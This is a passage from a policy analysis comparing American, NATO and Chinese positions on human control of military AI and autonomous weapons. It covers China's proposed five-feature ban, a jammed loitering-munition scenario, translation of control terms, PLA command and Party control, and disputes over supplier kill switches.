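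The PLA has evidently not yet achieved independence from American technology. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, published in February 2026, found evidence that the PLA was still seeking advanced American-designed chips and using language models trained on American hardware.

### Ethics, effectiveness or political safety?

Chinese authors mostly present unreliable AI as a military problem, as might be expected in journals for weapons engineers. They fear that it will miss targets, be fooled by decoys or lose the trust of the soldiers using it. These concerns give them a practical reason to want better testing, even if they never mention ethics. Zhao and Su even suggest that tiny drones could release "high-energy chemical weapons" to kill important people, although China has joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The phrase may be a mistake in the article or its translation, but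 the passage is clearly about military effectiveness.

Some authors in this literature worry that AI cannot distinguish combatants from civilians, and one of the seven categories into which Bresnick sorted his articles covers moral, ethical and legal questions. But PLA authors and officials often raise ethics when discussing the United States. When Google loosened its limits on military uses of AI in 2025, a PLA social media account warned against "opening Pandora's box". Shi Haiming and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology argued that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country", a standard Chinese description of the United States, to intervene abroad. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, answering a question about American policy, called for human control of all such weapons (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*,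 2026).

Criticism of an opponent is weak evidence of restraint at home, though it can be sincere. American officials also prefer to discuss the dangers of Chinese weapons. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, an article on how American military AI affects stability between the two countries, the civilian scholars Ding and Jiang (2025) blame Washington for raising the risk of nuclear war. They recommend that China strengthen its own intelligentized forces while promoting international rules. They also want the two countries to look for common interests, a suggestion that would serve little purpose in pure propaganda.

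Fear of escalation is not clearly a concern about either ethics or effectiveness. A drone could work well as a weapon, yet sink an American ship by mistake and leave China in a war it did not want. An officer could want to prevent that without any moral objection to autonomous weapons.

Political safety is the motive with the least published evidence. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", even though Chinese civilian regulators were issuing rules on the political content of AI output at the time. They suggest that military authors may assume any system the PLA adopts will already meet the Party's requirements.

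If so, they may be overlooking a conflict between political safety and reliability. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, warns that models built to fit Party ideology could make the PLA's analysis less objective. Suppose a commander asks such a model how strongly people in Taiwan would resist an invasion. A model trained on official claims that most of them welcome unification could give a politically acceptable answer that understates the resistance, and the commander might send far too few troops.

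## What has the Chinese government said about human control of military AI?

Since 2021, Chinese diplomats have told other governments that people must control weapons that use AI, while PLA writers argue about how much a machine should decide. The diplomats have gone further than most of the military literature on the ability to stop a weapon once it is running. But the only ban China has proposed covers a kind of weapon that almost no armed force would want.

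### "Human suspension at any time"

China made its first proposal on military AI on 13 December 2021, according to Xinhua (2021). Its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted it to a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) says that countries must keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control and try to ensure "human suspension at any time".

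The second part is weaker because it requires only an effort. For example, a navy whose underwater drone cannot receive radio signals could say that it had tried to keep the drone under human control. The ministry also did not explain which weapons are "relevant", or whether control belongs to the operator, a commander or the political leadership.

The ministry asked countries to keep improving the "security, reliability and manageability" of AI. "Manageability" probably translates the noun form of *kekong*, which later English texts render as "controllable". The ministry also asked countries to train operators and avoid the "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences. The paper sets no tests or failure rates, and it addresses all countries rather than the PLA.

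### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

China was more specific in August 2022, when it submitted a paper to the CCW's group of government experts on autonomous weapons. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. The unacceptable kind has five features:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or has other sufficient means, to kill.
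2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. Impossibility of termination: once the operation has started, nobody can end it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenario or target.
5. Evolution: the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggested a treaty, modelled on the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, against weapons with "all of the five characteristics". Such a treaty would cover little, as the examples below illustrate.

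| Weapon | Lethal | No human control | Cannot be stopped | Indiscriminate | Evolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's anti-missile gun that a sailor supervises | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Homing missile with no data link, fired at a chosen ship | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Drone with no radio link that searches for radars | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Simple anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
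| Imaginary drone swarm that attacks anyone it meets, ignores all commands and retrains itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the real weapons, the mine comes closest to having all the features, lacking only the ability to learn. Even the radar-hunting drone's "yes" for autonomy is debatable, because if launching a weapon counts as human intervention, only weapons that launch themselves have that feature.

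The fourth feature makes the ban nearly redundant, because the laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot be aimed at a military target. The fifth is hard to apply, because a drone that finds a better route around a hill has in some sense exceeded expectations. China encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution. It also described the list as "not limited to" these five features, which could make the ban even narrower if a weapon also had to have every feature added later.

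The Chinese government says acceptable weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy" but must always be under human control. The weapons must be reliable and comply with the laws of war, and people must be able to suspend them "at any time".

This leaves a large gap between unacceptable and acceptable weapons. The radar-hunting drone fits neither category, because it lacks two of the five features of an unacceptable weapon but cannot be suspended in flight, as an acceptable one must be. China did not explain what should happen to such a weapon. It wanted countries to "decide on their own specific measures", which would let the drone's owner decide.

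The paper is also inconsistent about reconnaissance. It treats scouting drones as outside the "killing chain" and therefore harmless in humanitarian terms, however autonomous they are, but two paragraphs later it lists "observation" as the first link in that chain. The second description is more realistic, because if a scouting drone misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher, a battery ashore may fire at the bus and kill its passengers.

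### What later texts kept and dropped

The next major text, the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023), covers AI as a whole. One sentence deals with armed forces and calls on all countries to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. Another calls for AI that "always remains under human control", but it is addressed to "R&D entities" (organizations that develop AI) and does not mention weapons. The Initiative also opposes "disrupting the global AI supply chain", a complaint about control over supply.

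China addressed weapons again in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* finds that the chapter on emerging fields, including AI, is new compared with the 1995 and 2005 white papers. The English version of the 2025 white paper published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for "safe, reliable and controllable" military AI and for human control of all relevant weapons "to prevent unauthorized actions".

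The word "unauthorized" suggests control by leaders more than control by operators. It could also cover a drone that strays from its mission, but it doesn't fit well with a drone that hits the wrong ship during an approved attack.

The white paper does not repeat the demand that suspension be possible at any time. This may be for brevity, since the passage on military AI is only a few paragraphs long and cites the 2021 position paper as China's proposal. On reliability, the white paper adds "the necessity to establish a quality control system" but does not describe the system or specify who would run it.

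China also promised in the white paper not to join an AI arms race, while continuing to advance its "military intelligence". A Chinese diplomat used almost the same sentence in February 2026, and the Chinese wording in 聯合新聞網's *大陸代表：不與其他國家開展AI軍備競賽* refers to "intelligentization", meaning the adoption of AI by the military, rather than to spying. China therefore plans to keep building AI into its forces but doesn't describe this as an arms race.

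China submitted another *Working paper* (2025) to the CCW in the same month as the white paper. Its paragraph on military AI mentions the laws of war and the need to limit civilian casualties, but not human control or the five features, though it refers readers to the 2021 position paper.

Officials have mostly repeated the short formula in 2026. In February the diplomat Li Chijiang said weapons should "always remain under human control", as quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. In March the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, made the same demand in the English version of his remarks, which China Daily (2026) reported. The Chinese text calls for humans to lead military uses of AI but lacks the sentence about weapon systems, which was apparently added for foreign readers.

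In May Meng Xiangqing, who led China's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence conference in Singapore, went slightly further. He opposed both developing and using "lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control", according to Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*. A June white paper on global governance calls for "meaningful human control" of weapons, according to *China proposes global AI body, urges stronger governance of space, emerging technologies* (Mahmud, 2026). Campaigners for a treaty often use that phrase, although the wording may be the reporter's paraphrase.

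### A commitment or a convenient definition?

Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China leaves out a wide range of autonomous weapons, including many that it is developing, by requiring all five features at once. Under China's idea of human control, a person could also just supervise a weapon without approving each attack.

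Mako adds that China supports a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states have agreed on definitions and scope. The CCW works by consensus, so China can help delay the agreement it is waiting for. China abstained when a UN committee voted in 2025 to speed up work on rules. It was not among the five states that opposed a similar resolution in October 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons*, 2026).

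China's definition looks very narrow compared with the expert group's draft. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which easily covers the radar-hunting drone. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the expert group was describing weapons to discuss, while China was describing weapons to ban. Several delegations stressed that a weapon covered by the expert group's description would not automatically be prohibited, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

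A 2022 proposal by seven European states is a better comparison because it also separates weapons to ban from weapons to regulate. It would outlaw weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*. This ban is narrow too, since an officer who launches a drone arguably keeps it within a chain of command. But a weapon would not have to kill indiscriminately or teach itself new skills to be banned.

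Chinese delegates don't accept that their definition is narrow. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, quotes researchers who interviewed some of them. The delegates thought that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. They had a reason to defend their government's paper, but their fear is plausible and would explain why they aimed their ban at extreme weapons.

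It does not explain all five features, however. If the United States built a drone that attacked only Chinese radars, and that nobody supervised or could stop, the delegates' ban would not cover it, because the drone would be selective and might never learn anything new. Yet this is presumably the kind of weapon the delegates fear. A ban written to address that fear would have needed only the first three features.

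The standard for acceptable weapons is better evidence of sincerity. Taken literally, "suspended by human beings at any time" would rule out some of the weapons that Chinese naval authors want, such as drones that attack without contact with the rear. A government that only wanted cover could have chosen softer words. Apart from any humanitarian concern, the Party also has reason to mean what it said, because it does not want a weapon to start or prolong a fight it has not approved, and a stop command helps prevent that.

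Strongly worded commitments do little, though, when each country chooses its own measures and nobody checks them. China's proposed ban covers the features that matter least to a working army and leaves the most important one, the ability to stop a weapon, to national discretion. The sceptics are therefore right about the ban, even if Chinese leaders sincerely want their own weapons to be stoppable. China could answer much of the criticism by agreeing to ban any lethal autonomous weapon that nobody can stop. It had not done so by November 2026, when the CCW's members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

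### Do the diplomats speak for the PLA?

Most of these statements come from the foreign ministry. Its arms control department sends officials such as Li Chijiang to summits, and China's disarmament ambassador speaks for the ministry in Geneva. The State Council Information Office, which belongs to the civilian government, issues the white papers. The PLA takes its orders from the Party's Central Military Commission, so neither the ministry nor the information office can order it to install a stop command.

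Military representatives use similar language, including Jiang, who speaks for the defence ministry, and Meng, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University. *PLA Daily* also regularly assures readers that final authority stays with human commanders, although Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep this promise. These statements show that the military accepts this position in public, but not that it has written it into requirements for its weapons.

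Xi Jinping links China's diplomats and its military because he leads the state and chairs the Central Military Commission. He announced the 2023 Initiative himself, as the ministry noted in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), so an officer could hardly contradict it openly. But the Initiative calls only for a prudent and responsible attitude from armed forces, while the demand for suspension at any time comes from diplomats.

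China's November 2025 white paper describes a standing mechanism, which includes the foreign and defence ministries, for the treaty against biological weapons, and regular meetings between ministries for chemical weapons. It names no such body for military AI, partly because China has joined treaties on biological and chemical weapons, whereas no treaty on military AI exists for it to carry out.

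As a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, China must review whether new weapons are lawful, and this duty could serve a similar purpose. Mako points out that China reveals very little about these reviews, and that other major powers are also secretive about the autonomous weapons they are building. The PLA does not appear to have published any order requiring reviewers to reject an autonomous weapon that nobody can stop.

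## Do the American, NATO and Chinese texts ask for the same thing?

All three sides want people to be able to stop a weapon that goes wrong. They differ over a weapon that is working as designed but that nobody can reach. Only the United States has published detailed rules on testing.

In the table, the American column combines the Department of Defense's 2023 directive and five principles with President Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11. NATO's column uses its six principles. The Chinese column draws mainly on the 2022 working paper, but also on the 2021 position paper and the 2025 white paper.

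| Matter | United States | NATO | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use defined | Yes, "explicit, well-defined uses" | Yes, "explicit, well-defined use cases" | Not required |
| Testing required | Yes, in detail, but with no maximum failure rate | Yes, including certification | No tests specified, only a "quality control system" |
| Testing against an enemy | Yes, against opponents who adapt | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though states should consider battlefield "confrontation" |
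| Ability to stop | Disengage or deactivate if behaviour is unintended; break off or ask the operator if limits cannot be met | Disengage, deactivate or take other steps if behaviour is unintended | Suspend "at any time" |
| Who may stop it | Trained operators, who must have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions | Not stated | "Human beings", without saying which |
| Accountability | Personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop and use | One of the six principles | Users need training and must obey the law; no responsible official named |
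| Protection from outside interference | Cybersecurity and anti-tamper devices; no vendor or adversary able to disable a system | Tests must cover security | Weapons must be "secure"; no measures specified |
| Legal force | An order to the Department's own staff | A political commitment | A proposal to other governments |
| Exceptions | Four classes exempt from senior review; waivers for urgent need | None stated | Each state chooses its own measures |

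The American column is the fullest partly because the directive instructs the Department's staff, while China's papers address foreign diplomats. It would be fairer to compare the directive with a PLA regulation on testing, but the PLA does not appear to have published one.

The American directive and the Chinese working paper also share a gap. The directive leaves out software that is not part of a weapon system, and the working paper treats autonomy outside the "killing chain" as harmless. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. NATO's principles cover such software because they apply to all military AI.

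### Forty munitions and a broken radio link

Suppose an army launches 40 loitering munitions, small drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. They are programmed to destroy air-defence vehicles in a five-kilometre square within 30 minutes. Two minutes after launch, jamming cuts the radio link. Ten minutes later, a dozen cars and buses full of families drive into the square.

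Under the American rules, the munitions are autonomous because they select their own targets, so they need both senior reviews. They might not need the reviews if an operator chose a specific missile battery before launch and the designers intended no autonomous mode. According to Just Security, the military, relying on doctrine and policy alone, already fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they can operate fully autonomously.

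The designers have to plan for jamming, because the directive lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure. Their design must also take account of risks to non-targets, but it doesn't have to make the munitions turn back when the link fails. The operator must obey the law of war and the rules of engagement at launch, which should include considering who might use the road. Once the link has gone, the operator can do nothing, and the directive sets out no further steps for them.

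When the buses arrive, the commander's earlier instructions determine what the munitions must do. The directive limits each attack by time, area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". If the commander ruled out attacks within 100 metres of civilian vehicles, a munition that cannot keep to that limit must end its attack, because it cannot get further instructions from the operator. Without such a limit, the directive's rule on constraints would let the munitions keep searching for targets for the remaining 18 minutes.

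A strike that kills civilians may not count as an "unintended engagement", because the directive's definition includes collateral damage only at "unacceptable levels", beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A munition that hit a bus after misidentifying it as a radar truck would clearly meet the definition, but one that hit a real radar truck and killed the driver of a passing car might not.

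NATO's principles give much less guidance, although NATO has confirmed that all six apply to autonomous systems that use AI. Designers must define a use case and test the munitions within it. If that use case is attacking vehicles where there are no civilians, the buses put the munitions outside the conditions they were tested in, but the published principles don't specify what should happen next. They also don't mention lost links or limits on time and area. The operator's instructions would come from whichever ally launched the munitions, so British and Turkish crews could have different orders for identical weapons.

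China's working paper is potentially the strictest of the three. It says people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, and nobody can suspend these munitions after the second minute. Read literally, it would have required the designers to make the munitions break off as soon as the link failed, ten minutes before the buses arrived. A more lenient reader could argue that the munitions had a working stop command until the enemy jammed it, and that the 2021 position paper only asks states to try. Under either reading, the munitions fall outside China's proposed ban, because they attack only certain vehicles and do not teach themselves new skills.

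The working paper also says that operators should be thoroughly trained and that the munitions should comply with "distinction, proportionality and precaution". These are the legal duties to tell military targets from civilians, to avoid excessive civilian harm and to take care in an attack. It does not explain how a munition that nobody can communicate with would comply if, for example, attacking a radar truck would endanger people on a nearby bus.

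None of the American, NATO or Chinese texts specifies what a munition should do after it breaks off an attack. If 40 armed drones merely suspend their attack near a busy road, they will circle until their batteries run out and then come down there. Designers could instead make them fly home, disarm their warheads or dive into an empty field.

The laws of war apply regardless of these policies. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. But it isn't obvious to whom this must become apparent, because the operator can no longer see the road and a program that labels an object "bus" has no legal duties.

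The US Senate's stalled draft would bring the American rules closer to China's wording because it requires a way to intervene in or end an attack. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would also have to record the data and logic they use to choose targets. That would be difficult here because each munition destroys itself on impact and cannot transmit its records while the enemy is jamming it.

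### Which differences hold up?

The American, NATO and Chinese texts only partly match the expected pattern, in which the sides agree on operator control but differ on leadership control, test standards and legal duties to civilians.

The American, NATO and Chinese texts agree on operator control, but only in general terms. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including the United States and China, have affirmed a common list of guiding principles, and NATO has promised to align its work on autonomous weapons with them. One principle, recorded in a CCW GGE (2022) working paper, is that people must remain responsible for decisions on using weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". But the list also allows human-machine interaction to "take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life. A commander's judgment before launch could satisfy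 that, and so could a stop command that works throughout the flight, though the two lead to opposite results in the case of the 40 munitions.

The American and Chinese texts do not clearly differ in how they word legal duties to civilians. China's working paper mentions distinction, proportionality and precaution, and a later one says that states should "strive to minimize collateral casualties". China has also joined Additional Protocol I, which the United States has never ratified. The United States is stronger on procedure, because its directive publicly sets out its legal reviews, while China reveals very little about its own.

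The difference over testing is larger, though no side has published a reliability figure that a weapon must meet. A single figure would not be enough anyway, as the example of the 40 munitions shows. Suppose each munition mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target 1 percent of the time, and each inspects all 12 vehicles. That makes 480 chances for a mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of no mistakes is 0.99⁴⁸⁰, or less than 1 percent.

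But the munitions run the same software, so they may all make the same mistakes. If their errors match perfectly, there are only 12 independent chances of a mistake, and the probability of no mistake rises to about 89 percent (0.99¹²), but when a mistake does happen, all 40 munitions misidentify the same bus. Testers who had tried only single munitions would not know whether the munitions' errors were independent or shared. The directive requires testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which should lead them to test the munitions together. NATO and China have published no equivalent requirement.

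The US may have more standards than it makes public. The White House text of NSPM-11 lets officials classify the standard testing methods that Trump ordered, and calls for publication only "where appropriate".

The American and Chinese texts both call for leadership control of AI. NSPM-11 asks for AI that respects the chain of command, which it defines as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". China's white paper calls for human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". An American or Chinese general could endorse either sentence. The two countries differ in who heads the chain of command, an elected president under a constitution in the US and the Party's Central Military Commission in China, but neither sentence mentions this. NATO's principles have no equivalent, presumably because each ally keeps its own chain of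 command.

### What gets lost between Chinese and English

Translation may explain some of the apparent agreement between the texts and some of the apparent change in China's position. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which the American reliability principle lists separately. In English, China asked in 2022 for weapons that were "secure, reliable, manageable" and in 2025 for military AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable". Both phrases probably translate the same formula, *anquan, kekao, kekong*. An English reader could easily conclude that China had become less worried about hackers and more worried about accidents, even if only the translation had changed.

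The 2022 working paper can't settle the question. The UN document is marked "English only", so there is no official Chinese version to show which word was translated as "manageable".

Stopping a weapon raises a similar problem. Chinese has two verbs pronounced *zhongzhi*. 中止 means to break off something that may resume, and 终止 means to end it for good. An interpreter who hears the word has to work out from context which one is meant. China's working paper requires that people be able to "suspend" an acceptable weapon. The inability to "terminate" an operation is one of five features, and a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. If the choice of words was deliberate, a weapon that people can pause meets the first requirement even if nobody can cancel its mission. The Pentagon's "disengage or deactivate" covers both pausing and ending.

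American terms are no easier to translate. A Chinese translator might reasonably render "governable" as *kekong*, but that word also suggests Party authority and domestically made chips, which the Pentagon did not intend. The directive's "human judgment" also differs from China's "human control", because an officer can exercise judgment once, before launch, whereas control suggests an ongoing activity.

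English-language analysis can blur the terms further. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, says that China considers weapons without "meaningful" human involvement unacceptable and that the rest need "appropriate" involvement. Campaigners for a treaty favour "meaningful", while the Pentagon favours "appropriate". Neither word appears in China's 2022 working paper, which requires acceptable weapons to be "always under human control". Mako may be drawing on other Chinese statements, but his summary makes Beijing's standard look more like Washington's than the paper does.

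Researchers disagree about how much the similar vocabulary means. Bresnick thinks it reflects similar problems, Kania thinks it reflects borrowed ideas that may yet diverge, and Mako sees humanitarian language that leaves China free to act as it chooses. They could all be right, since Bresnick studied writing by engineers, Kania by strategists and Mako by diplomats. None of them set out mainly to compare the terms. Translators also have little to work from, since even "loss of control" over AI has no established Chinese definition.

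### Why the same worry about suppliers divides the two states

The American and Chinese governments both fear that an outsider could switch off their weapons. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes NSPM-11 as barring companies from disabling a military system without approval, but the memorandum also denies them the ability to do so. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always turn it off, so the armed forces would probably have to run the model on computers they control.

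American officials worry about a model's training as well as its off switch. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that, at a May hearing on the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside "the kill switch in real time" because the Pentagon would still find the model unpredictable.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, welcomed the appeals court's September ruling against Anthropic because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He was treating control over supply as part of leadership control. A Chinese political commissar might well agree, but PLA authors worry mainly about foreign chips and backdoors, whereas Michael was talking about an American company.

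The two states cannot easily cooperate on this worry, because each one's remedy harms the other. If China learns to make its own advanced chips, the United States loses the leverage that its export controls provide, whereas China loses nothing if American drones get a better stop command. In NSPM-11 Trump also told intelligence agencies to treat foreign AI that threatens American security as a priority, and ordered help for American companies against "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of an American one. China opposes "disrupting the global AI supply chain".

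Each government also has a reason to want the ability to disable its rival's military systems, even though it refuses to let anyone disable its own. An American spy agency that found a way to disable Chinese drones probably wouldn't tell Beijing about the flaw. The two governments could easily write a joint pledge that no outsider may disable a military system, but it would be very hard to keep. China could read the pledge as a promise to lift the chip controls, while the United States could sign it and still tighten them.

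## Does an army's style of command change how much control it wants over machines?

The US Army teaches officers to state a goal and let subordinates work out how to reach it. In the PLA, a commander shares authority with a political officer, and both answer to the Communist Party. The evidence suggests that this difference in command style mostly affects who holds control over machines and why they want it, and has less effect on how much control each army asks for.

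### Mission command

Under mission command, a commander states the intent and lets subordinates choose how to carry it out. The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea to Prussian reformers who concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. One of its American examples is an April 1864 letter in which Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's resources, but left the plan to Sherman.

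The manual lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to act when their orders no longer fit the situation. Suppose a colonel orders a company to keep the enemy from crossing a river before dark, but does not say where to put its guns. If the enemy starts building a bridge five kilometres upstream, the captain should move there, even if she cannot reach the colonel for permission.

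Commanders consider a unit's training, the legal and ethical uncertainties, and how far they trust the people involved when deciding how much freedom to give subordinates. A helicopter assault needs tight coordination, so it leaves less room for initiative than a pursuit does. Commanders can delegate authority in both cases, but they stay responsible for what their subordinates do with it.

### Party control

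In PLA units, a Party committee makes the final decisions. According to *Should Modern Western Militaries* (2026), an article from the US Marine Corps University, a standing committee of five or six leading members decides all "major issues", including military affairs, personnel and logistics. The political commissar is usually its secretary and the commander its deputy secretary, though the two are formally equal. T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army study, reports that political officers serve at every level from the company up and are responsible for loyalty to the Party, morale and discipline.

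If a missile brigade wanted software to assign its targets, the committee would presumably treat that as a major issue, so the commander could not settle it alone.

Decisions are less collective at the top. Under the "Chairman Responsibility System", Xi Jinping holds personal authority over the armed forces as chairman of the Central Military Commission. Lim suggests that Xi may see the commission as increasingly ceremonial, because operational authority runs through him and his personal staff.

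Each style of command supports two opposite arguments about machines.

| Argument | What it predicts about fielded systems |
|---|---|
| Party control raises the demand for controllable AI | Weapons act only on authority from above, and headquarters can override them |
| Party control lowers it | Software takes over decisions that officers used to make, with few human checks |
| Mission command makes delegation to AI easier | Weapons get a broad goal and choose how to reach it, even when out of contact |
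| Mission command makes it harder | AI gives advice or does narrow tasks, and people keep the decisions on using force |

### An unpredictable machine as a political risk

The first argument is that the Party should want machines to be more predictable than its officers. The Party insists that its army use force only with its permission. A drone that sank a foreign patrol boat by mistake would break that rule, and Xi would find it hard to avoid the blame because he has claimed personal authority. The Party can control an officer by promoting him, threatening him or having a commissar watch him, but these methods don't work on an algorithm.

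An experiment reported in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* fits this argument. According to the newspaper, a team led by senior engineer Jia Chenxing gave an "AI commander" supreme authority in computer war games involving all branches of the PLA, but confined it to the laboratory. The newspaper links the project to the principle that "the Party commands the gun". But ordinary caution would explain the confinement equally well, since no army would let an experimental program run a real war.

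Lim searched *PLA Daily* from January 2018 to June 2026 and counted articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision or responsibility when forces use AI. The count rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of the increase reflects growing interest in AI, because articles mentioning the subject rose from 967 to 2,513. The share of those articles that gave a commander the final decision or responsibility rose only slightly, from about 5 percent to 6 percent.

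The newspaper gives mostly military reasons. Lim counts well over 20 arguments about commanders and the battlefield for every one about Party control. This fits the silence on political reliability that Wang and colleagues noticed. Lim cautions that operational language can serve political purposes in the PLA, where professional duty and Party control are not separate. And because his method counts key phrases, it measures how often the newspaper uses an argument but not why.

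The PLA clearly states publicly that it wants a human in charge. There is much less evidence that Party control is the reason, since American officers, who have no commissars, want the same.

### Software in place of distrusted officers

The opposite argument is that leaders who distrust their officers may prefer software. A program can't be bribed or join a faction, and it may compare 50 possible convoy routes better than a weak commander. On this view, the Party would accept less operator control because it doubts the operators' loyalty and competence.

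There is good evidence of distrust within the PLA, which criticizes some of its own officers as having the "five incapables". The analyst Dennis Blasko told a US congressional commission that such phrases start as full sentences and later shrink to slogans, which outsiders may dismiss as propaganda. He found that since 2006 the PLA had expressed doubt in general self-assessments about its ability to win a modern war, and had more recently questioned the leadership of "some" commanders and its own loyalty to the Party.

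The removals of senior officers suggest the same thing. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's second-in-command after Xi, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. They lost their seats on the state's military commission on 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The Party expelled both men on 21 September for "serious discipline and law violations", according to China Military's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

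Of the commission's seven members, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin remain. Zhang is a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. In October the Party promoted him to its Politburo, and Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* notes that he is its only military member. Below the commission, *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, found that newly promoted generals lead key commands but that acting or unconfirmed officers appear to hold many other senior posts.

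It is harder to show that this distrust creates demand for AI. Lim cites a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who suggest that China's leaders may look to AI decision aids to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), published by the American think tank FPRI, likewise describes AI war games and planning software as a substitute for the combat experience Chinese officers lack.

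These are outsiders' interpretations, and there are other explanations. The PLA took up intelligentized warfare years before the present purge, and some Chinese officers saw AI mainly as a chance to overtake the United States. Some of the removals may have more to do with money than loyalty. Infobae's *Xi Jinping amplía la purga de generales de alto rango en China* (2026) quotes the political scientist Victor Shih, who points out that hundreds of billions of dollars in procurement pass through the commission each year.

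The same report describes the fall of Zhong Shaojun, a confidant Xi had once put in charge of watching for corruption in the commission. His case shows a weakness in the argument for replacing officers with software. People still have to write the program, choose its training data and install its updates, and a leader who can't trust even a confidant has little reason to trust those people.

*PLA Daily* also gives almost no support to the idea that AI could replace commanders. Lim concludes that if software is taking over from weakened commanders, the leadership is imposing a change that its own newspaper has argued against for years.

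Purges could also make the software worse. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*, frightened officers are more likely to censor themselves and obey blindly. If a brigade reports that 30 of its 36 missile launchers work when only 20 do, planning software will assign targets to ten launchers that cannot fire. The Central Military Commission evidently knows that false reporting happens, because rules it issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results".

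Lim found 24 *PLA Daily* articles that used the term for data fabrication in the first half of 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. None of the articles he searched connected political pressure to lie with the quality of data for military AI. PLA authors may not have noticed the connection, or they may be unable to publish it. He adds that the problem mainly affects software that relies on human reports. A program that recognizes ships in radar returns, for example, doesn't depend on whether officers exaggerate their units' readiness.

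NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* finds that PLA researchers consider AI-enabled command central to future war but expect it only in the distant future.

### Giving orders to a swarm

Mission command might make American officers more willing to delegate to machines, because they already delegate to people. An officer used to giving a captain a goal and a deadline could give the same to a drone swarm. Under the doctrine, units should also keep operating when they lose contact with headquarters, and autonomous weapons are meant to handle that same situation.

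Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, come close to this argument. Benjamin Jensen teaches at the Marine Corps University and Jake Kwon is an Army major general. They think a soldier could give an autonomous swarm an objective, its purpose and any limits, and the software could return an estimate of whether the mission is feasible.

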